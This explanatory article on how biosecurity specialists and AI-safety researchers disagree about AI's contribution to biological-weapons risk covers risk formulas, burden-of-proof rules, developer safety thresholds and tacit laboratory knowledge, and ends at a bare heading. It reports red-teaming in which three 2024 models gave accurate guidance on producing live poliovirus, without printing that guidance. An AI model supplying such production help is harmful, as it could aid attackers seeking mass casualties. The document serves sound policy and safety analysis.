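# How biosecurity specialists and AI-safety researchers disagree about AI and biological weapons

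## Who disagrees about AI and biological weapons, and over what?

Biological weapons use diseases, or poisons made by living things, to harm people, animals or crops. States have built such weapons, and a few terrorist groups have tried to. Biosecurity specialists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety both worry about these weapons, but since about 2023 they have disagreed over how much AI adds to the danger. Biosecurity specialists work on preventing or responding to the spread of disease, whether it is released deliberately or by accident. They tend to think that AI has changed the risk only modestly so far. AI-safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, and they tend to see a bigger change coming sooner.

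These are tendencies, since many people and organisations belong to both groups and some hold the view more common in the other one. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have spent decades in laboratories to describe how the groups' starting points differ. AI researchers start by looking for the steps in making a weapon that AI could ease, while practitioners start by looking for the steps that limit what anyone can make.

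The disagreement is mostly about people using AI to make biological weapons. Some researchers also worry that an AI system could pursue such a weapon by itself, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that any system has started to do so.

### The terms of the argument

The main treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, bans work on organisms and toxins according to its purpose. Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, explains that it does not matter which organism or technology a state uses, so the use of AI makes no legal difference. Because the ban depends on purpose, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may own much the same equipment. The difference between a dangerous organism and a weapon matters more for the dispute about AI. To use an organism as a weapon, somebody has to produce it in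 quantity, keep it stable and deliver it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studies weapons programmes and is among the best-known sceptics. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she complains that most assessments of new technology consider only the organism and leave out these later steps.

The disagreement involves two kinds of AI. A large language model (LLM) is a general system that learns mainly from text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Researchers used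 two of these tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published the same result for a new human pathogen.

The distinction between chatbots and biological design tools is becoming less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe chat interfaces that let people without specialist training operate the design tools. But two people can still seem to disagree when one is thinking of chatbots and the other of protein models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares a report on AI and biology from the US National Academies with another that stresses a different part of the field and conveys a very different level of urgency. The National Academies concentrated on design tools and judged that these could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own.

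Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, makes this comparison. Others use the word more broadly. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, applies it in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) to any lowering of technical, operational or motivational barriers, which includes much that no experiment has measured.

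Uplift also depends on who is using the AI. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack enough practical ability, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills to use the information. A state programme gains least in relative terms because it is already capable, but a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. Bengio and colleagues list as an open question whether AI mainly helps novices, meaning people without laboratory training, or mainly makes skilled actors more efficient.

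Researchers who study how scientists work distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, as in a laboratory protocol, from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. LLMs work with words, so how much they could help someone make a biological weapon depends in large part on how much of the necessary knowledge can be put into words.

### From intention to harm

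An attack has to get through several stages, and each dispute about AI concerns one or more of them:

1. **Intent.** Somebody wants to cause mass harm and chooses disease as the means.
2. **Skill and materials.** They acquire the training, equipment and biological material, or recruit people who have them.
3. **Production.** They make the agent in working form and in sufficient quantity.
4. **Release.** They get it to its first victims before anyone stops them.
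5. **Spread.** The disease passes from person to person, or dies out. (Some agents, such as anthrax, do not pass between people in this way, and the harm then depends on the release itself.)
6. **Response.** Doctors, health agencies and governments notice the outbreak and contain it, or fail to.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, turns a similar sequence into arithmetic. He works at GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, and he models one scenario only: a single person or a very small group who tries to start an epidemic with a virus. His formula is

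A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered, and O is the share of those who could also do so in the real world, where suppliers check orders and police investigate. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which Righetti defines as 10,000 deaths or more, and D is the number of people the epidemic would kill.

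Because the terms are multiplied together, one very low value greatly lowers the whole product. If AI weakens two barriers at once, those effects also multiply. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt, and that safety comes from several imperfect barriers in a row.

He also grades the evidence for each term. He rates it good for the number of people with the right education, because statistics exist, and for the toll of an epidemic, because natural pandemics offer a guide. He rates it poor for laboratory success, the share who would try, and the chance of an epidemic. He notes that experts disagree about laboratory success and the share who would try.

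Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object to the form of the calculation as much as to any number in it, because it estimates each stage separately. In her account, each stage needs different expertise, trouble at one can ruin the work of another, and coordinating them all over time is among the hardest parts. A chain of independent probabilities can leave out that difficulty. Righetti's third term, O, includes some of it for a lone attacker, but probably not what a large programme faces.

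### Who is in each group

"Biosecurity" covers several professions that work on different parts of the problem. Bench virologists know what it takes to grow and handle a virus. Public-health planners think about spread and response, and many of them are more familiar with natural pandemics than with deliberate attacks. Arms-control scholars study treaties, inspections and the intentions of states. Social scientists such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reconstruct how past weapons programmes were organised and why they struggled.

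Biosecurity specialists disagree with one another about AI. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts, most saw new risks but they differed on the size and urgency of the threat. In 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024), one expert says that the time available to tackle major technical challenges has "collapsed", and another that the field is in the hype phase that every new technology has. According to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, the interviewees were a hand-picked sample of government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, so the interviews show that views vary but reveal little about how common each view is. An established biodefence body can also be very worried. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asserts that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological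 threat landscape."

AI safety is a younger and looser field. Evaluators test what models can do and whether people do better with them. Forecasters such as Righetti try to turn those results into probabilities. Policy researchers work out how companies and governments should respond. This field has sceptics too. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, among others, reviewed the research in December 2024 and found no immediate risk from current models. By the following April, however, OpenAI had judged that its models were approaching its "high risk" level.

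A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks describes two extreme views. Some people expect AI to surpass every human mind and invent a virus that brings down civilisation, while others think virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do. The commentary places two biologists, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, on the dismissive side. Both are AI experts with experience in designing synthetic viruses, so ignorance of the other field apparently doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

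Some people and organizations are in both camps. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at the MIT Media Lab, is one of the most prominent voices on the worried side. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes his reaction to five cases of suspected misuse that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Esvelt saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but he was troubled by the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology and two problems outside AI: drug and vaccine supply chains that depend on raw materials from abroad, and falling public trust in the agencies that would have to respond.

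SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with the AI company Scale AI and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley on Zhang and colleagues' study of novices. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology brings together biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts. Guerra has worked in both fields, first on biosecurity policy at the White House after a doctorate in cancer research, and then building the US government's capacity to test AI models for national-security risks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account by a researcher who helped the biology group Active Site run a trial with 153 novices in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological materials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain will draw on £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

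The two sides talk to each other. Righetti thanks both Esvelt and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for discussions that informed his model, although neither necessarily endorses it.

### The five cruxes

A crux is a disputed point that would change a person's overall conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose a virologist dismisses the danger from AI only because she thinks novices will fail at the laboratory work. Laboratory skill is then her crux, and a trial in which novices succeeded should change her conclusion. If she also believes that nobody capable of making a biological weapon would want to use one, the same trial could change her mind about novices without changing her conclusion.

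Five questions account for most of the substantive disagreement. The table gives each group's typical answers, but many individuals would give the other group's answer to at least one question.

| Crux | Stages concerned | Typical biosecurity answer | Typical AI-safety answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory skill | Skill and materials, production | Written advice cannot replace practice at the bench. | Models now supply much of the coaching that once took an expert. |
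| History | All six | Well-funded programmes struggled, and attacks have been very rare. | That record comes from a world without these tools. |
| Pace | Skill and materials, production | Living things and physical experiments do not speed up like software. | Models improve faster than anyone can test them, so plan for the next ones. |
| Motive | Intent | Disease is slow and hard to aim, so attackers choose something else. | If many more people become able, a very few willing ones are enough. |
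| Defence | Release, spread, response | Most of the tools for a good defence already exist. | Attackers need one gap, and defenders have to close them all. |

On some points, the evidence supports both sides. On pace, Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast, which supports the worried view, but also that most dangerous thresholds remain uncrossed, which supports the sceptical one. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that testing lags behind the models, which is a reason for worry. They also thought that the variability of biology and the role of tacit knowledge make the models' real effect hard to measure, so a sceptic can fairly ask how anyone knows that the effect is large.

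Motive seems to be the row least related to technology. Olvera points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so an attacker's choice between them stays much the same. But Sundaram notes that AI already shapes what people read about health and security, so it might also change opinion on whether biological weapons are useful or necessary.

Disagreement about defence hardly follows professional lines. A workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarised in CGSR (2026), concluded that the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available but that nobody has yet combined them into a working system. A RAND team judged in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* that biology currently favours the attacker. Both conclusions could be right, since attackers could have the advantage until the defensive technologies are combined.

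### How one stage can change the total

Experts can use similar models and still reach very different conclusions. Righetti gives the example of Bunn and Mueller, two scholars who did so when studying nuclear terrorism.

For a biological example, imagine two analysts who use round numbers close to Righetti's. Both accept that about 100,000 people in the world could make a dangerous virus today without being caught, and that highly capable AI with no safeguards would raise this to a million. They also agree that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. They differ only over intent, because the first thinks one capable person in 20 million would attempt an attack in any given year, while the second thinks one in two billion would.

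For the first analyst, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 1%, and expected deaths from 2,500 a year to 25,000. (Righetti's own simulations, which use ranges instead of single values throughout, give about 14,000 with AI.) For the second analyst, AI raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.01%, and expected deaths from 25 a year to 250.

The two analysts agree that AI makes such an attack ten times as likely but disagree about whether that matters much. Righetti equates 12,000 extra deaths a year with roughly $100 billion in damage, the level that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The first analyst expects nearly twice that many extra deaths, and the second expects about a fiftieth as many. Another trial of laboratory skill would not narrow their disagreement, because they already agree on that point.

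## What does each group accept as evidence?

A trial may not settle even a disagreement about laboratory skill, because biosecurity specialists and AI-safety researchers learned different ways of judging what a result shows and how much proof they need before acting on it.

Sociologists call a profession's shared habits for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as evidence an epistemic culture. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared the cultures of high-energy physics and molecular biology by observing scientists at work.

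*The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, an earlier essay of hers, describes physicists who rarely deal with the particles they study. An experiment can last twenty years, and they spend most of that time designing the detector, predicting how it will behave and working out its errors. When a search finds nothing, they publish a limit, a mass below which the particle is unlikely to exist. When theorists offered about 45 rival descriptions of the inside of a proton, the experimenters preferred to run their calculations with all of them and include the spread of the answers in their uncertainty.

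Molecular biologists work with cells, animals and chemicals every day. They would rather visit a laboratory where a technique works than learn it from the written protocol. When an experiment fails, they usually try variations until one succeeds, without first working out the cause. Knorr Cetina does not regard this as better or worse science than the physicists' approach, since each suits its material. A physicist can calculate a correction for a detector's flaws, but a biologist whose tool produces the wrong protein has to remake the tool.

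Knorr Cetina did not study weapons or AI safety, but her comparison fits parts of this dispute quite well. A forecaster who runs a model with a wide range of assumptions and reports the spread is doing roughly what the physicists did. A specialist who doubts that anyone could learn to grow a virus from a chatbot shares the biologists' distrust of written protocols. (Knorr Cetina herself thought that AI programs were less likely to reproduce this kind of bodily skill, though she was writing about the AI of the early 1990s.)

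### What each group learns from

Scholars of biological weapons rely on archives, interviews with former weapons scientists, laboratory experience and peer review. This evidence shows how whole programmes worked, including the role of managers and suppliers, which no test of an AI model covers. But there are few cases to study, governments kept many of the records secret, and the research takes years.

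AI-safety researchers mostly study the models themselves. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can score, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous help out of a model. They plot scores over time to guess what the next model will do. And because the worst outcomes are rare and enormous, they multiply small probabilities by large harms, as Righetti does, and may treat the product as a reason to act even when every probability in it is shaky. (Whether such forecasts deserve more trust than case studies is a dispute of its own.)

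These methods are quick, which matters because new models come out often. Anthropic (2026) lists five new Claude models released between July and early October 2026, so a peer-reviewed study of any one of them will probably appear after its successor. The weakness of these methods is that a high score on biology questions is only indirect evidence of success in a laboratory.

Plenty of people use both kinds of evidence. Righetti interviewed experts to fill in his formula, and biologists write many of the benchmarks.

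### Two burdens of proof

The sharper disagreement is over who has to prove what.

One position is that governments and companies should act once somebody has demonstrated an effect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends this position for regulation in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, arguing that early regulation often responds to fears and perceived vulnerabilities. She first wants data from observing scientists who use AI in real experiments, to learn what they manage to do, where they get stuck and how they get past it. The US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health could help gather this data. She does not think AI is harmless, but she objects that analysts who start from the worst case can overlook the difficulties an actual user would have.

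The other rule is to act when nobody can rule out serious help to an attacker. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expressed this view in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not claiming to know that its new model was dangerous, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

Neither rule works if taken literally. No ethical experiment can run all the way from a malicious plan to an outbreak, so anyone who insists on seeing the whole chain will get proof only from an attack. Nor can anyone show that a model gives attackers no help at all, any more than they could show it for a university library. In practice, sceptics accept partial tests, such as trials with harmless organisms. The cautious side asks whether a model adds much to what the internet already offers, and accepts some doubt about the answer. The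 two sides still disagree about how complete a test has to be and how much doubt is too much.

### A sceptical review from machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers require a danger to be demonstrated before they accept it, as strictly as any historian of weapons programmes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues at a conference in June 2025, updates the December 2024 review that found no immediate risk from the models of the time, and sets out its full argument. The paper's conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

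The review examines two routes to harm. In the first, an LLM helps somebody find information and plan an attack. The review lists four tests of this. One did not compare LLMs with the internet. Two compared people who had an LLM and the internet with people who had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not say how many people took part or whether the difference was statistically significant.

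A non-significant result from a small study is weak reassurance. If AI doubled people's success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 25 people in each group would miss that effect more often than not. One of the two comparisons had 45 participants, and the other had 100. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples but still take the results to suggest that LLMs added little to the risk.

In the second route, somebody uses a biological design tool to invent or improve a pathogen or toxin. The review found that these tools still failed in unexpected ways at their ordinary tasks, that data to train them was scarce and expensive, and that mainly states or highly skilled users could exploit them. To show how hard the biology is, the review quotes a veteran of the Soviet weapons programme on how complicated it is to produce a new bacterial strain, which is the kind of testimony that historians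 of these programmes use.

Much of the review is now out of date. The models in those tests, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are more than two years old, and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on a newer model before the conference version appeared. The review also identified no experiment that connected an LLM's advice to the later steps of an attack, but researchers have since observed 153 novices working in a wet lab.

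Peppin and colleagues' criticisms of method have held up better. They asked for proper comparison groups and for research on the whole path from plan to release. They also noted that AI-safety papers and the established literature on managing biological risks seldom cited each other. They thought dismissing the danger would be irresponsible but placed it in the future, so people who work in machine learning evidently do not all hold the alarmed view.

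### How developers have decided

Anthropic said in May 2025 that its policy required stronger protections unless it had established that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. It had established this for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not yet for Claude Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These included filters that check conversations for a narrow class of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might relax these protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

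Anthropic later said that, because of better test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. As with the physicists' limits, when a model fails its tests, evaluators can name a level of ability that it has not reached. They lose that limit once the model passes, but they still have not shown that a novice could build a weapon.

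OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later when it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and calls the decision precautionary. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for expert review. OpenAI then used almost the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

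Some security organisations, as well as AI companies, support the cannot-rule-it-out rule. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI for choosing the "High" rating without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same. NTI has long worked on nuclear and biological weapons.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it was judging models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, which require rare expertise. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. It had judged Opus 5 the same way in July.

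Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had placed in CB-1 out of caution. Anthropic did not claim to have measured the effect. In its summary of another September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, so sixteen months after Opus 4 it was still acting on a danger it could not confirm.

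Its case on CB-2 is more specific. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly says that novices cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong. Anthropic nevertheless restricted the model's help with biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but put only the narrower filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model.

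A threshold's wording also affects what counts as evidence. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a third-party service that tracks company documents, records a change in Anthropic's definition of CB-2. The earlier definition concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The later one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the entry is accurate, a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old definition but would not meet the new one.

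### What each mistake costs

Each rule goes wrong in its own way:

| Rule | If the model gives no serious help | If the model does give serious help |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a demonstration | Nobody loses anything. | Attackers can use it without safeguards until a study or an attack reveals the danger. |
| Act unless someone can rule it out | Scientists lose useful answers, and money goes on a threat that isn't there. | Safeguards are already running, though some attackers may get past them. |

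False alarms do harm. Anthropic admitted in May 2025 that its filters might sometimes affect legitimate questions, and the wider restrictions on Opus 5.5 presumably affect more of them. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds the risk of holding back medical and industrial uses and of paying for programmes that don't work. Repeated false alarms may also leave people less willing to believe a correct one.

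A simple rule for weighing the two mistakes is to act when

p > C ÷ H

where p is the probability that the model gives serious help, C is the yearly cost of the precaution, and H is the harm that the precaution would prevent each year if the model is in fact dangerous.

The two imaginary analysts disagree only about how many capable people would attempt an attack. If the model is dangerous, the first expects 22,500 extra deaths a year and the second expects 225. Suppose filters that cost $100 million a year would prevent half of those deaths. At Righetti's rate of $100 billion for 12,000 deaths, H is about $94 billion for the first analyst and $0.94 billion for the second. The first should therefore want the filters if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.1%, and the second only if it is above about 11%.

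Regulation that had the same effect as the filters but cost the whole field $10 billion a year would raise the first analyst's cut-off to about 11%. The second analyst would reject the regulation even if she were certain that the model was dangerous.

So the burden of proof a person prefers may partly reflect what they already believe about attackers. It should also depend on how easily a measure can be reversed. Somebody can support Anthropic's filters and still agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about regulation, because a law is much harder to undo than a company's filter. Waiting for evidence also becomes riskier when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since it can't take the copies back. But the formula doesn't give a value for p, which the two groups would find hardest to agree on.

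### Openness and secrecy

AI safety developed close to computer science, where security researchers have a strong tradition of disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company responsible, waits perhaps 90 days for a fix, and then publishes the details so that others can learn to find similar flaws. A newcomer with that background may find it strange when biosecurity specialists discourage people from even looking for weaknesses, and may suspect the specialists of hiding something.

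Software and biology have different norms for publishing weaknesses because their remedies differ. A software company can send out a repair that users can install cheaply. A vaccine against a newly described biological threat may take years, and protecting everyone in the meantime could be extremely expensive. Publishing a biological weakness may therefore help attackers long before it helps anyone else.

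Not all biologists favour secrecy. The field's older habits come from work on natural disease, where no enemy is looking to misuse published research, and they are in some ways more open than those of computer security. Much of the pressure for secrecy comes from people who worry about engineered pandemics, many of whom share funders and colleagues with AI-safety researchers.

Whichever side has the burden of proof, nobody can test a scenario that a specialist refuses to describe, so she can't convince a sceptic or be corrected by one. Junior researchers end up deferring to senior ones without hearing their reasons, and officials who have to pay for a precaution are in much the same position.

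Developers' reports have this problem too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says the full text has more detail on information that could help attackers, on business secrets and on unfinished analyses. An outside reader usually can't tell which of these explains a particular gap, and only the first relates to biological weapons. Some omissions are hard to justify on safety grounds. Knowing how many people took part in Anthropic's test of Claude 3 would not have helped an attacker, but it would have helped Peppin and colleagues judge the result.

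DNA suppliers face a similar choice with the lists of dangerous sequences they use to check orders. If the lists were public, more scientists could look for mistakes in them, but so could attackers. One compromise for both the lists and developers' tests is to let independent reviewers see the confidential material and publish only their conclusions, though everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

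## How large a barrier is hands-on laboratory skill?

A common reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn a novice into a weapon-maker is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, an idea from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from things that "we know but cannot tell". His later and better-known version is that we can know more than we can tell. One example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may have a completely wrong theory about it.

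Polanyi explains this by saying that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball will miss. A coach can help by studying the movements and describing some of them, but the pupil still has to find out how to combine them. Polanyi thought that any instruction leaves a gap like this, which the pupil has to close by their own effort.

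He thought recognising things works in much the same way. Doctors learn to recognise a disease, and taxonomists learn to recognise an insect, through years of practice, and neither can list all the signs they use.

The existence of tacit knowledge does not establish how large a barrier it is. People can learn some tacit skills, such as riding a bicycle, without a teacher, and Polanyi accepted that closer study could put some tacit knowledge into words. The size of the barrier also depends on how long someone working alone would need to learn what cannot be put into words.

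### Knowledge that no one person holds

Polanyi wrote mostly about the tacit knowledge of individuals, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, argues that groups have it too. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes personal, communal and organisational knowledge.

Personal knowledge is the skill a scientist builds up over years, partly unconsciously. Others acquire it by working beside that scientist for a long time, often without either side noticing it. Communal knowledge is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisational knowledge consists of an institution's habits, including how it divides up work and whether people with a problem can find the colleague who has solved it. She argues that no one person can hold all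 three kinds, and that a group needs them all to reproduce an earlier weapon.

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for Iran or North Korea. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says she first thought this policy was sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes the money kept whole teams together and so preserved the communal knowledge that made those teams dangerous.

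Experts can also be unaware of how much they know. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he answered that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

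Another of her examples comes from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The test involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of its scientists visited a British laboratory and showed that he greased the thread with oil from human skin, while his hosts used animal grease. The British then needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

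Both sides could use this story. The trick fits into one sentence, so a chatbot could pass it on if somebody had written it down. But the British scientists knew the trick and had watched it work, and they still needed a year of practice.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main historical case is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The plant's staff received extensive written protocols and samples of the organism, but they could not make the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to their site. The whole effort took five years and produced a weapon different from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also went into production only after its designers helped on site.

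Expertise in civilian biology didn't remove the delay. In the podcast, she describes how Vector, another Soviet facility, recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. Its staff still spent about five years learning the work. American veterans told her they had started with no experience of such weapons and needed about two decades.

Stepnogorsk is good evidence that protocols and samples were not enough to get a weapons factory running, but it is weaker evidence about a lone attacker with a chatbot. The need for tacit knowledge delayed the Soviet state by several years but did not stop it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the plant as ready to produce several hundred tons of anthrax and other agents if war broke out with the United States. Also, someone who wanted to start an epidemic with a contagious virus would not be trying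 to run a factory.

Soviet management may also explain part of the delay. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. She counts bad management as one of the barriers, so she does not see this as an objection to her argument. *Barriers to Bioweapons* adds that the same factors held back smaller programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and that hidden programmes suffer most because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading. A lone attacker would not need to keep secrets from colleagues, but he would also have no colleagues to learn from.

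For AI, the most important detail of the Stepnogorsk case is how the visiting designers helped. A good model might now do part of their job if they mainly answered questions, but not if they mainly gave demonstrations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not separate the two kinds of help, and her own theory implies that the visitors might not have been able to either.

### The case that most of it can be written down

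In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments should stop assuming that the need for tacit knowledge protects us. The paper is one of the most direct criticisms of the sceptical position.

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey do not count knowledge as tacit once somebody has put it into words. They then break the supposedly tacit part of a project into smaller "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that an LLM can put each of these into words.

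They support this with a case from outside biology. Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist, built a working bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no scientific training and worked alone, mostly from material he found online, but he completed several difficult chemical syntheses. His notes, partly a laboratory diary and partly a manual for others, describe how he chose between alternatives and dealt with a series of unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses.

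They also questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing live poliovirus, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. These dialogues show that the models could write good instructions, but not that a novice could have followed them.

The Norwegian case is a different kind of evidence, because someone did carry out the work. He read what he could find and then practised until he succeeded, and he did so in 2011, when no chatbot could help him with his mistakes. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill without a teacher. The skill may still have been impossible to put into words, since Polanyi expected pupils to learn through practice what instructions leave out. But for estimating the risk, it matters more that he managed without a teacher, because an attacker has no reason to care whether his skill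 counts as tacit.

However, one success doesn't show how often self-taught people manage such chemistry. Brent and McKelvey picked a man who is known because his bomb worked. To estimate that rate, we would also need to know how many people tried and gave up.

### Does the comparison with chemistry hold?

Sceptics reply that living things are harder to handle than chemicals. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that a trace of contamination hardly matters in most chemistry, whereas in biology an unwanted organism multiplies. Her interviewees describe laboratory biology as an apprenticeship in which months of failure are normal, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. A person in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to find out why their cultures were dying, or might never find out.

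Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that organisms react to their surroundings in ways people often cannot measure, and that experience with one organism does not transfer well to another. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single preparation. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home.

Brent and McKelvey compare how complex the operations are, while Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discuss how reliably they work. A biological procedure can have fewer steps than a chemical one and still fail more often. Breivik's success is poor evidence about reliability in biology because his materials did not grow, die or mutate between attempts.

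The sceptics may exaggerate the difficulty too. A reader who says they have worked with DNA commented on Olvera's essay that most of the tasks she describes require only basic coordination and ordinary training, and that her examples of extreme fragility are exceptions. This is one anonymous comment, but the point is reasonable, because students do learn these techniques and sceptics naturally tell stories in which something went wrong.

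Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that arguments like Brent and McKelvey's rest on too narrow a definition of tacit knowledge. She accepts that scientists can put some of it into words when they work together and talk. But she thinks analysts mistake this part for the whole, treating tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that haven't been published yet. A list of tips would leave out what a person does unconsciously and what only a team or an institution knows. Even perfect instructions would still be explicit knowledge, which users have to adapt to their own laboratories.

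This reply seems strongest for a large weapons programme, with many specialists and several stages to coordinate. It is less clear how much communal knowledge one person needs to produce a small amount of a known virus. Brent and McKelvey's argument is strongest for this second case, which Righetti's model of the lone attacker also covers, so the two sides are partly discussing different weapons.

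Revill and Jefferson, who study how states and terrorists might acquire biological weapons, take a position in between, arguing that information technology has already eroded some, but not all, aspects of tacit knowledge. If they are right, the size of the barrier depends on which aspects remain. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing AI models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

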